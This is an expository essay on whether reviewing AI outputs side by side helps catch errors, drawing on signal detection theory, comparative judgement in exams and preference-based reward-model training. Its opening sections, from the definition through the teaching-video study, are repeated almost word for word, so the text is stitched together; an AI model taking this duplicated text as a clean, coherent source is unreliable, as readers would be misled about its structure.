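# Reviewing AI outputs side by side rather than one at a time

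## What it means to review AI outputs side by side

A reviewer is a person or model that checks AI outputs, such as summaries or answers to questions, for errors. Most reviewers compare one output with its source, accept it or send it back, and then open the next. In side-by-side review, the reviewer sees two or more outputs at once and can compare them with each other. Developers who train language models have long asked people which of two answers they prefer, but researchers have done much less work on whether seeing outputs side by side helps reviewers find mistakes.

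In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses a language model to summarise 1,000 claims, and 100 of the summaries are wrong. One gives the wrong date of loss, and another leaves out an exclusion in the policy. The reviewer doesn't know how many summaries are wrong or which ones.

An error rate of 10% is within the range that audits of real systems report. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the splint, but the least experienced left it in. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite a higher rate from a census of three commercial products that write up medical consultations, where 31.3% of 565 notes had at least one verified failure.

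### Four separate choices

Side-by-side reviews can have little in common beyond showing AI outputs on the same screen. Anyone who sets one up decides how many outputs to show, what to ask about them, whether they all answer the same task, and how to pick them, often without noticing that these are separate choices.

The number of outputs on the screen changes how people look at them. In *Seeing Twice*, Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed fifteen volunteers eight pictures from one image-generating model, then the pictures that four models had made from the same prompt. Some participants noticed things they had missed. One had seen only that the "interns" in the first set were all outdoors, but with four sets in view, she saw that darker-skinned workers wore construction clothes and lighter-skinned ones wore office clothes. However, four participants said they had moved from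 inspecting individual images to taking in the overall pattern, which is a poor way to find one wrong detail. The single model always came first, so participants may have noticed some things partly because they were looking a second time. The pilot did not measure error rates.

A reviewer can be asked for a pairwise preference (which of these two is better?), an absolute verdict (is this one right?), marks on the specific errors, or the odd one out. The answer to one of these questions may not help with another. For example, the evaluation protocol in *ScholarPeer* (2026), a work on automated peer review, has people score two AI-written reviews of a paper individually before comparing them, partly on which made fewer errors, and the review with fewer errors may still have several. The best display also depends on the question. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) merged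 many outputs into a single branching graph and compared it with a plain list. People were more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets was more varied, and did better with the list when they had to find specific differences.

A reviewer can infer different things from five drafts of one claim summary than from five summaries of different claims. If four drafts of the same claim put the loss on 3 March and one puts it on 8 March, at least one draft is wrong. Across five different claims the dates should differ, so the reviewer can compare only how the summaries are written and might notice that one is oddly short or lacks a policy number. The prompts in *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) likewise present answers to different questions as a batch, meaning a set of outputs to review as one unit. The instructions are to find outputs with suspicious reasoning or a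 missing final answer.

The last choice is how to pick the outputs, and the reviewer cannot tell from the screen how that was done. Ten summaries drawn at random from the 1,000 will contain one wrong summary on average, and about 35% of such draws will contain none. A reviewer told to name the worst of the ten will name one even if none is wrong. As in audit sampling, ten summaries picked because an automatic check had marked them as doubtful would be a bad guide to the other 990.

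### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to flag

Suppose the claims reviewer flags 134 of the 1,000 summaries, and 44 of the flagged ones are wrong. The hit rate is the share of wrong summaries flagged, 44 out of 100, or 44%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct summaries flagged, 90 out of 900, or 10%. The two rates have different denominators. Correct summaries outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so even with a false-alarm rate of 10%, two thirds of this reviewer's flags (90 of 134) are mistaken.

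Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how observers pick faint signals out of noise, turns the two rates into two more useful quantities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who supervise AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to monitoring AI systems. In this model, each summary gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong summaries give more on average, but the two groups overlap because some correct summaries look odd and some wrong ones read well. The reviewer flags a summary when the evidence exceeds a threshold.

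Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, and assuming that both groups follow normal curves of equal spread, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

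c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28. For the claims reviewer z(0.44) is −0.15, which makes d′ = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13 and c = −½(−0.15 − 1.28) = 0.72. A d′ of zero would mean that the reviewer flags wrong and correct summaries equally often. A positive c means reluctance to flag, and a negative c means readiness. (If a reviewer catches every error, or none, z becomes infinite; the usual repair adds half to the count and one to the total before dividing.)

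Suppose a manager complains about the 56 wrong summaries that got through, and the reviewer responds by flagging anything slightly doubtful. The first three rows below show this reviewer at three thresholds, with the same d′. The fourth shows a reviewer who has become better at telling wrong summaries from right ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong summaries flagged (of 100) | Correct summaries flagged (of 900) | Share of flags that are right | d′ | c |
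|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 44 | 90 | 33% | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| More suspicious | 68 | 225 | 23% | 1.13 | 0.11 |
| Very suspicious | 87 | 450 | 16% | 1.13 | −0.57 |
| More discerning | 76 | 90 | 46% | 2.00 | 0.28 |

A very suspicious reviewer catches the most errors without having learned anything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore warns that scoring a test only on errors caught rewards suspicion, and it recommends placing true but surprising statements among the errors.

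AI reviewers show the same pattern. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) had language models check 300 synthetic credit memos against six requirements, either in one call or split among three calls to the same model. With the smallest model, splitting the work raised the share of defects caught from 61% to 73% and the false alarm rate from 16% to 25%, which works out to a d′ of about 1.28 in both cases.

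In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed only what appeared next to the output. Five models accepted or rejected an assistant's recommendation, with or without an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken. When the evidence was not labelled with the option it described, a detailed account raised false alarms (rejections of correct recommendations) from 39% to 60%. Hits (rejections of incorrect ones) stayed at 99% or above. Sensitivity (d′) rose only from 2.42 to 2.66, while the decision criterion (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.59, which means the extra material mainly made the models more willing to reject recommendations. A second output is also extra material, so a rise in rejections under side-by-side review could have the same cause.

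Fox and colleagues tried to make LLM judges (language models that grade other models' outputs) better at spotting omissions in clinical notes. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and searching automatically for better prompts changed the balance between hits and false alarms, but didn't make detection good enough to use. Results improved somewhat when they changed the task so that the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one.

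Suspicion can still be worthwhile. In the second row of the table, the reviewer catches 24 more errors than in the first but also raises 135 more false alarms. That is an improvement if a missed error does more harm than about six false alarms, which may well be true when a claimant wrongly loses a payout. But the insurer can already get this result for free by telling the reviewer to be stricter, so side-by-side review has to do better than that instruction.

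### How well people check without a comparison

The rates of 44% and 10% come from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), which tested an AI judge that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored twelve videos on ten dimensions by themselves. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each dimension and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers had secretly shifted some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and they kept 26 of these planted errors after checking that a viewer could verify each one from the video. Counting an agreement of 1 or 2 as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. The experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct score 77% of the time, close to the 79% that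 the equal-variance model predicts for a d′ of 1.13, so the model describes these reviewers reasonably well.

It is uncertain how far the figure carries over to insurance claims. Claims reviewers might miss more errors, because few write their own summary first, whereas the experts had worked out their own score before they saw the AI's. The experts' instructions also warned them that the assistant could be wrong. But claims reviewers might miss fewer errors because a date of loss is much easier to settle than teaching quality, which is partly a matter of taste. The experts' own blind scores agreed only moderately, and a single researcher, who had read the AI's comments, decided what counted as correct. I doubt a claims department would measure exactly 44%, but it is sensible to start by assuming that a reviewer misses around half the errors.

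## What it means to review AI outputs side by side

A reviewer is the person or model that checks an AI system's outputs, such as summaries or answers to questions, for errors. Most reviewers check one output at a time. They compare it with its source, accept it or send it back, and open the next. In side-by-side review, the reviewer sees two or more outputs at once and can compare them with each other. Developers who train language models have long asked people which of two answers they prefer, but researchers have studied much less whether seeing outputs side by side helps reviewers find mistakes.

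In a hypothetical case, an insurer has a language model summarise 1,000 claims, and 100 of the summaries are wrong. One gives the wrong date of loss, and another leaves out an exclusion in the policy. The reviewer doesn't know how many summaries are wrong or which ones they are.

An error rate of 10% is plausible given audits of real systems. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the splint, but the least experienced left it in. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher figure from a census of three commercial products that write up medical consultations, in which 31.3% of 565 notes had at least one verified failure.

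### Four separate choices

Side-by-side reviews all show AI outputs together on one screen, but they otherwise have little in common. Anyone who sets one up chooses how many outputs to show, what to ask about them, whether they all answer the same task, and how to pick them, often without noticing that these are separate choices.

Seeing more AI outputs at once changes how people look at them. In *Seeing Twice*, Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed fifteen volunteers images that one model had generated from a prompt, then images from four models for the same prompt. Some participants noticed things they had missed. One had seen only that the "interns" in the first set were all outdoors; with four sets in view, she saw that darker-skinned workers wore construction clothes and lighter-skinned ones wore office clothes. But four participants said they had shifted from inspecting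 individual images to looking for the overall pattern, which is a poor way to find one wrong detail. Participants always saw the single model first, so some of what they noticed later may have come from looking a second time. The pilot did not measure error rates.

Depending on the question, reviewers may give a pairwise preference (which of these two is better?), give an absolute verdict (is this one right?), mark specific errors, or pick the odd one out. An answer to one question may not answer another. In the evaluation protocol of *ScholarPeer* (2026), a work on automated peer review, people score two AI-written reviews of a paper individually before comparing them, partly on which made fewer errors. Even so, the review with fewer errors may still have several. The best display also depends on the question. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) merged many outputs into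 a single branching graph and compared it with a plain list. People were more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets was more varied, but did better with the list when finding specific differences.

A reviewer can draw different conclusions from five drafts of one claim summary than from five summaries of different claims. If four drafts of the same claim put the loss on 3 March and one puts it on 8 March, at least one draft is wrong. Across different claims, the dates ought to differ, so the reviewer can compare only the form of the summaries and notice, for example, that one is oddly short or lacks a policy number. The prompts in *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) call for the second kind of comparison. They present a batch, a set of outputs reviewed as one unit, in which every answer belongs to a different question, and ask for those with suspicious reasoning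 or no final answer.

The last choice is how to pick the outputs, and the reviewer can't see how it was made. Ten summaries drawn at random from the 1,000 will contain one wrong summary on average, and about 35% of such draws will contain none. A reviewer told to name the worst of the ten will name one even when none is wrong. Ten summaries that an automatic check had already marked as doubtful would be a bad guide to the other 990 because, as in audit sampling, items picked for likely errors don't represent the rest.

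### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to flag

Suppose the claims reviewer flags 134 of the 1,000 summaries, and 44 of the flagged ones are wrong. The hit rate is the share of wrong summaries that the reviewer flags, 44 out of 100, or 44%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct summaries that the reviewer flags, 90 out of 900, or 10%. About two thirds of this reviewer's flags are mistaken even though the false-alarm rate is only 10%, because there are nine times as many correct summaries as wrong ones.

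Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how observers pick faint signals out of noise, turns the two rates into two more useful quantities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who supervise AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to the monitoring of AI systems. In this model, each summary gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong summaries give more on average, but the two groups overlap, since some correct summaries look odd and some wrong ones read well. The reviewer flags a summary when the evidence exceeds a threshold.

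Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, and assuming that both groups follow normal curves of equal spread, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

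c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28. For the claims reviewer z(0.44) is −0.15, which makes d′ = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13 and c = −½(−0.15 − 1.28) = 0.72. A d′ of zero would mean that the reviewer flags wrong and correct summaries equally often. A positive c means reluctance to flag, and a negative c means readiness. (If a reviewer catches every error, or none, z becomes infinite; the usual repair adds half to the count and one to the total before dividing.)

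Suppose a manager complains about the 56 wrong summaries that got through, and the reviewer responds by flagging anything slightly doubtful. The first three rows below show the same reviewer, with the same d′, at three thresholds. The fourth row shows a reviewer who has become better at telling wrong summaries from right ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong summaries flagged (of 100) | Correct summaries flagged (of 900) | Share of flags that are right | d′ | c |
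|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 44 | 90 | 33% | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| More suspicious | 68 | 225 | 23% | 1.13 | 0.11 |
| Very suspicious | 87 | 450 | 16% | 1.13 | −0.57 |
| More discerning | 76 | 90 | 46% | 2.00 | 0.28 |

A very suspicious reviewer catches the most errors without having learned anything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore warns that a test that scores only errors caught rewards suspicion, and recommends placing true but surprising statements among the errors.

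AI reviewers show the same pattern. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, had language models check 300 synthetic credit memos against six requirements, either all in one call or divided among three calls to the same model. With the smallest model, dividing the requirements raised the share of defects caught from 61% to 73%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 16% to 25%. d′ works out to about 1.28 in both conditions.

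Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, changed only what appeared next to the output. Five models accepted or rejected an assistant's recommendation, with or without an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken. When the evidence had no label showing which option it described, a detailed account raised false alarms (rejections of correct recommendations) from 39% to 60%. Hits stayed at 99% or above and d′ rose only from 2.42 to 2.66, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.59, a shift toward rejecting. A second output is also extra text, so a rise in flags under side-by-side review could have the same cause.

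Fox and colleagues tried to make LLM judges, language models that grade other models' outputs, better at spotting omissions in clinical notes. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and searching automatically for better prompts changed the balance of hits and false alarms but did not make detection good enough to use. It helped somewhat to change the task so that the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one.

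Being more suspicious can still make sense. In the second row of the table, the reviewer catches 24 more errors than in the first but also raises 135 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed error does more harm than about six false alarms, which may well be true when a claimant wrongly loses a payout. But the insurer can get the same result today just by telling the reviewer to be stricter, so side-by-side review has to do better than that.

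### How well people check without a comparison

The rates of 44% and 10% come from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), which tested an AI judge that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored twelve videos on ten dimensions by themselves. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each dimension and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers had secretly shifted some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and they kept 26 of these planted errors after checking that a viewer could verify each one from the video. Counting an agreement of 1 or 2 as a flag, the reviewers flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. A planted error drew lower agreement than a correct score 77% of the time, close to the 79% that the equal-variance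 model predicts for a d′ of 1.13, so the model describes these reviewers reasonably well.

It is uncertain how far the figure carries over to insurance claims. Claims reviewers might miss more errors, because the experts had worked out their own score before they saw the AI's and had been warned that the assistant could be wrong. Few claims reviewers write their own summary first. But they might also miss fewer, because a date of loss is much easier to settle than teaching quality, which is partly a matter of taste. The experts' own blind scores agreed only moderately, and a single researcher, who had read the AI's comments, decided what counted as correct. A claims department would probably not measure exactly 44%, but it is sensible to start by assuming that a reviewer misses around half the errors.

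Longer outputs do not seem any easier to review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing AI agent, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The agent leaves a trace, which records its steps with explanations and screenshots. In the first study, participants used the agent to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated one, and three of those six participants noticed.

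The second study tested three ways of summarising the trace. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is only approximate. The participants' reasons may be more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

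For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and tested it against the ordinary trace. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but the published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy differed only because they rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Any new display, including one that shows several outputs together, could likewise make people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more.

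### The argument in five premises

One participant in the agent studies complained that people can check an answer only along the path the agent took. Another wanted to see several options together, already compared. Both comments reflect the intuition behind side-by-side review, that reviewers need a second summary to get any hint of what else the model might have written. Concluding from this that reviewing a batch side by side makes all 1,000 summaries safer to use requires five premises, which the following sections test.

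1. Comparing outputs is easier than judging one alone. A reviewer who cannot say whether a summary describes the water damage correctly may still see that two drafts disagree about it.
2. The differences that comparison exposes are the ones that matter. Drafts also differ in length and tone, and a reader may notice those long before a wrong digit in the policy limit.
3. Reviewers who see the differences then mark more real errors. In the terms of the table, d′ has to rise. A fall in c would also produce more flags, and more hits with them.
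4. Errors are the exception in the batch. If the model misread the same exclusion in four drafts out of five, the correct draft is the one that looks odd.
5. The batch represents the outputs nobody reads. Fifty carefully checked summaries say little about the other 950 if somebody chose the fifty for being short.

Not every use needs all five. An insurer that pays for a check of every summary can do without the fifth, and one that shows summaries of different claims to its reviewer and asks for a separate verdict on each relies much less on the fourth. The third is harder to avoid, because a reviewer can find comparison easy, look at the right differences, and still approve the wrong summary.

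## Choosing the better output and judging whether it is right

The first premise, that comparing is easier than judging, goes back to 1927, when the American psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they place one thing on a scale. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, apply the idea to school essays and explain that comparison removes the effect of an examiner's severity. A severe examiner gives everything low marks, but can still pick the better of two essays because the severity applies equally to both.

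An exam board mainly wants to rank its essays correctly, but a claims reviewer has to decide whether each summary is right. The reviewer can tell which of two summaries is better without knowing whether either is right.

### From preferences to a scale

Thurstone's law of comparative judgement describes how often a reviewer will prefer output A to output B. Each output has some quality, a or b, but the reviewer's impression of it varies from one look to the next, following a normal curve. The reviewer prefers whichever output makes the better impression at that moment, so that

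P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(a − b) / √(sA² + sB² − 2r·sA·sB)]

Φ is the inverse of z and converts a point on the standard normal curve into the proportion below it. The two impressions have spreads sA and sB, and r is the correlation between the impressions. A generous mood that lifts both impressions makes r positive. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, assumes that both spreads equal s and that r is zero, which reduces the denominator to s√2.

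In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model with a logistic curve in place of the normal one:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Put another way, the difference in quality equals the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

Suppose fifteen reviewers compare three drafts of one claim summary. Ten prefer A to B, ten prefer B to C, and twelve prefer A to C, which gives A 22 wins, B 15 and C 8. To fit the Bradley–Terry model, a computer starts with equal scores, which predict 15 wins for each draft. A won more than 15, so its score goes up, and C won fewer, so its score goes down. The computer repeats this until the predicted wins match the actual ones. With C fixed at 0, B ends at 0.69 and A at 1.39. Those scores imply odds of 2 to 1 for A against B (ten of fifteen) and 4 to 1 for A against C (twelve of fifteen). Real data rarely fit the model this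 closely. Thurstone's Case V, fitted to the first two results, predicts that 80.5% of reviewers would prefer A to C, compared with 80% under Bradley–Terry, so the choice of model hardly matters here.

Fixing C at 0 was arbitrary. Adding 5 to all three scores would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Therefore, no score marks where summaries become acceptable. All three drafts may be correct, with A the best written, or all three may give the wrong date of loss.

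A developer can supply the missing reference point by adding items of known quality. Holmes, Black and Morin did this for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, in *Marking reliability studies 2017*. Senior examiners picked history answers that clearly represented different levels to serve as anchors, and other examiners placed new answers among them. An insurer could include a barely acceptable summary in the same way. This works better for judging clarity, which comes in degrees, than for checking a date of loss, which is either right or wrong.

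### When exactly one of two outputs is wrong

Signal detection theory shows how much a comparison can help under ideal conditions. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1 sees one summary at a time. Evidence of error averages 0 for correct summaries and d′ for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. An unbiased reviewer sets the threshold for calling a summary wrong halfway between the two averages, at d′/2. Wrong summaries land above the threshold with probability Φ(d′/2), and correct ones land below it equally often, so the reviewer is right with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%.

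If the same reviewer sees two summaries and is told that exactly one is wrong, the reviewer picks the one with more evidence of error. The evidence of error in the wrong summary minus that in the correct one averages d′, with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and so a standard deviation of √2. The reviewer chooses correctly whenever this difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.71), or 76%. The same formula gives the 79% that the model predicted for the teaching experts, whose d′ was 1.13.

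The reviewer is equally perceptive in both cases, with a d′ of 1. The extra seven points come from the promise, which turns evidence about one summary into evidence about the other. The better the left one looks, the more likely the right one is to be wrong. Without the promise, and with independent errors, the quality of the left summary is no evidence about the right one, so the reviewer can do no better than judge each against a threshold.

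Comparison can also help by cancelling noise. If tiredness or a badly written policy document shifts the reviewer's impression of both summaries, the shift drops out of the difference. With r = 0.5, and still with exactly one wrong summary, the denominator of Thurstone's fraction falls from 1.41 to 1 and the reviewer is right 84% of the time. This gain doesn't depend entirely on the promise that exactly one summary is wrong, because a second summary can show reviewers how harshly they are judging that day. The value of r for people who check AI outputs has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the formulas.

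### When nobody knows how many are wrong

The insurer cannot make that promise. If it shows its 1,000 summaries in 500 random pairs and errors are independent, the chance that both summaries in a pair are correct is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The last column assumes a d′ of 1.13 and a reviewer who chooses by accuracy alone.

| The pair contains | Share of pairs | Number of pairs | Result if the reviewer must reject one |
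|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct summaries | 81% | 405 | A correct summary goes back |
| One correct, one wrong | 18% | 90 | The wrong one goes back in 71 pairs |
| Two wrong summaries | 1% | 5 | One wrong summary goes back, one gets through |

In 82% of pairs, then, the preference cannot separate a right summary from a wrong one. The reviewer sends back 500 summaries, of which 76 are wrong and 424 are fine. A reviewer with the same d′ who read the summaries one at a time and sent back the 500 most doubtful would catch about 85 wrong summaries. The forced choice does worse because it rejects one summary from every pair, including the 405 pairs with nothing wrong in them, and can never reject both.

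Preferences are more useful for choosing between drafts. If the model writes two drafts for each of the 1,000 claims and the insurer uses the one the reviewer prefers, about 48 claims end up with a wrong summary instead of 100. In 38 of these, one draft is right but the reviewer picks the wrong one, and in the other ten both drafts are wrong. This roughly halves the error rate, but it requires a second draft and more reading, and nobody knows which 48 summaries are wrong. The gain is smaller if the two drafts tend to share mistakes.

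A reviewer who can call a tie doesn't have to send back a correct summary whenever both in a pair are right. But a tie means only that the two summaries seem equally good, so the reviewer would give the same answer for the 405 pairs in which both are right and the five in which both are wrong.

### Comparing and scoring in experiments

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments, each with 100 participants, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to give a number for each item or to say which of two items had the higher number. To compare the groups, they turned the numbers into orderings and counted a tie as half an error. Five of the tasks had known answers.

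| Task | Wrong orderings when comparing | Wrong orderings when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Misspelled words in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

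Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring in every row. In the two tasks without known answers, rating product taglines and search results, people who compared also disagreed with each other a little less than people who scored. The results suggest that people do not compare two items by first scoring each in their heads, even though those scores would be enough to rank them.

The spelling task is the closest to checking AI outputs, and its result is less encouraging. The comparers got 40% of the orderings wrong, when guessing would get 50% wrong. They took about a quarter of the time the scorers did, probably because they could go by an impression while the scorers had to find and count every mistake. Someone who has to correct the paragraph also needs to find every mistake, which takes the slower kind of reading.

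A comparison also carries less information than a number, so Shah and colleagues worked out when comparisons are still the better choice. Suppose people make n judgements of d items, spread evenly, and their scores have noise with standard deviation σc. The best achievable squared error per item, in the worst case, is dσc²/n. For comparisons with noise σo, under Thurstone's model, it is dσo²/n multiplied by a constant that the researchers could only place within a wide range. Both errors shrink at the same rate as judgements accumulate, so collecting more data doesn't change which method is better. The upper end of the constant's range is at least 80, so the theorem guarantees that comparisons do better only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores. The researchers also recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise, which is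 more useful in practice than the bound.

They also pooled the answers of five people at a time to estimate the actual quantities. For city distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, the two methods were about equal, at 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores. Comparisons gave a better rank order in all three tasks they analysed this way, but nobody in the seven experiments had to say whether an item was acceptable.

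### Comparative judgement in schools

Alastair Pollitt, an assessment researcher, proposed in 2004 that exam boards replace some marking with comparisons. To test the idea, Whitehouse and Pollitt asked 23 teachers and examiners to make about 150 comparisons each between geography essays from a set of 564. The software paired essays at random in the first round, then paired essays with equal numbers of wins. From the fourth round it paired essays of similar estimated quality, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one gives little information. Using earlier results to choose pairs in this way is called adaptive comparative judgement. The ranking had a reliability of 0.97, meaning that, under the statistical model, real differences between essays accounted for 97% of the spread in scores.

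Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, objected that adaptive pairing inflates that figure. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that it can produce reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data. Suppose all the essays are equally good and the judges choose at random. After three rounds, some essays have won every time by luck, and the software now pairs them mostly with each other. They would lose half their comparisons with the unlucky essays too, which would pull their scores back to the middle, but they rarely meet them. The reliability formula then counts the spread in scores as real differences in quality. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, a paper from Goldsmiths, where researchers developed the tool, accepts that Bramley found a problem in the adaptive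 part of the algorithm.

In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher (2018) analysed data on 150 English essays that different examiners had judged in several ways. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97 and random pairing 0.72, but the scores from random pairing predicted the pupils' other English results slightly better.

Benton and Gallacher then tested whether seeing two essays together improves the judgement. Seventeen markers had separately given each of the 150 essays an ordinary mark. For every real comparison between two essays, the researchers took one marker's marks for both and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They fed these artificial comparisons into the same statistical model. The resulting scores correlated 0.56 with the pupils' English coursework and 0.65 with their English literature grades. Scores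 from the real comparisons correlated 0.57 and 0.61, and a single ordinary mark only 0.48 and 0.54. They conclude that there is "nothing magical about placing two essays next to each other", and that most of the benefit comes from pooling many judgements and correcting for severe or lenient judges.

The people who made the real comparisons were experienced markers of that exam paper, while the seventeen markers had never marked it. If anything, that should have favoured the side-by-side judgements. Comparing a pair took about 3.5 minutes, against roughly 7 minutes to mark one essay. But each essay needed more than thirteen comparisons, so the whole exercise took as long as marking every essay three times, and it predicted other results about as well as marking them twice.

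Marking can be faster too. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026), fifteen experienced examiners compared pairs of essays. Ten of them also gave quick absolute marks, choosing a broad level for each of two criteria. Comparing a pair took 3.65 minutes, and a quick mark took 3.13. For 1,000 essays, three quick marks each would take 157 hours, and the scores correlated 0.71 with the pupils' marks on a similar essay. Six comparisons per essay would take 183 hours, for a correlation of 0.66. These results weaken the argument that comparing saves enough effort to make up for the repeated reading. They don't prove that quick marks are better, because each method used different essays and the differences in correlation between the new methods were not statistically significant.

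The examiners also ranked packs of ten essays, taking half an hour per pack. The correlation reached only 0.64, even though each essay appeared in seven or eight packs. Holmes and colleagues also found no advantage for ranking. Their examiners ranked 60 answers to each of three history questions, and these rankings were no closer to the principal examiner's than ordinary marks were.

Comparison suits essays because their quality comes in degrees and experts disagree about the scale. A claims reviewer checking a policy limit can look up the answer in a document. Much of the benefit of comparison in schools comes from cancelling out differences in how severely people mark, which matters less for the claims reviewer.

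### How developers train models on preferences

Language-model developers adopted comparisons on a large scale. An influential early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. Ranking K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36.

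The developers used these to train a reward model, a second network that gives each output a score. For a preferred output with score rw and a rejected one with score rl, training reduces the quantity

−log[1 / (1 + e^−(rw − rl))]

The expression inside the brackets is the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred output wins, so training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices more likely. The developers then trained the language model to write outputs that score highly.

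Ouyang and colleagues treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. When they had shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning the particular examples instead of what made answers better. A ranking of nine outputs produces 36 pairs, and each output appears in eight of them, so the model was trained on the same text repeatedly. Grouping the pairs also saved computation, because the network processed each of the nine outputs once instead of processing two outputs for every pair. All 36 pairs come from one person's reading of nine texts, so anyone who counts them as 36 independent checks will be far too confident.

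Like any Bradley–Terry scale, a reward score has no absolute zero, so it only shows how outputs compare. If all nine outputs in a ranking contain the same false claim, the reward model still learns to score the top-ranked one highest. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) describes training that also discards ties, because the formula needs a winner. In the paper's data, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model used as a judge, rated 47% of pairs equal. Discarding ties would remove any pair whose answers it found equally good or equally bad.

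### When ratings and preferences disagree

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether people who rate answers and people who compare them reach the same conclusions. Thirteen people rated a small language model's answers one at a time on a scale of 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs. The researchers pooled three people's judgements for each format and treated the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. The two formats gave the same result for only 41% of pairs.

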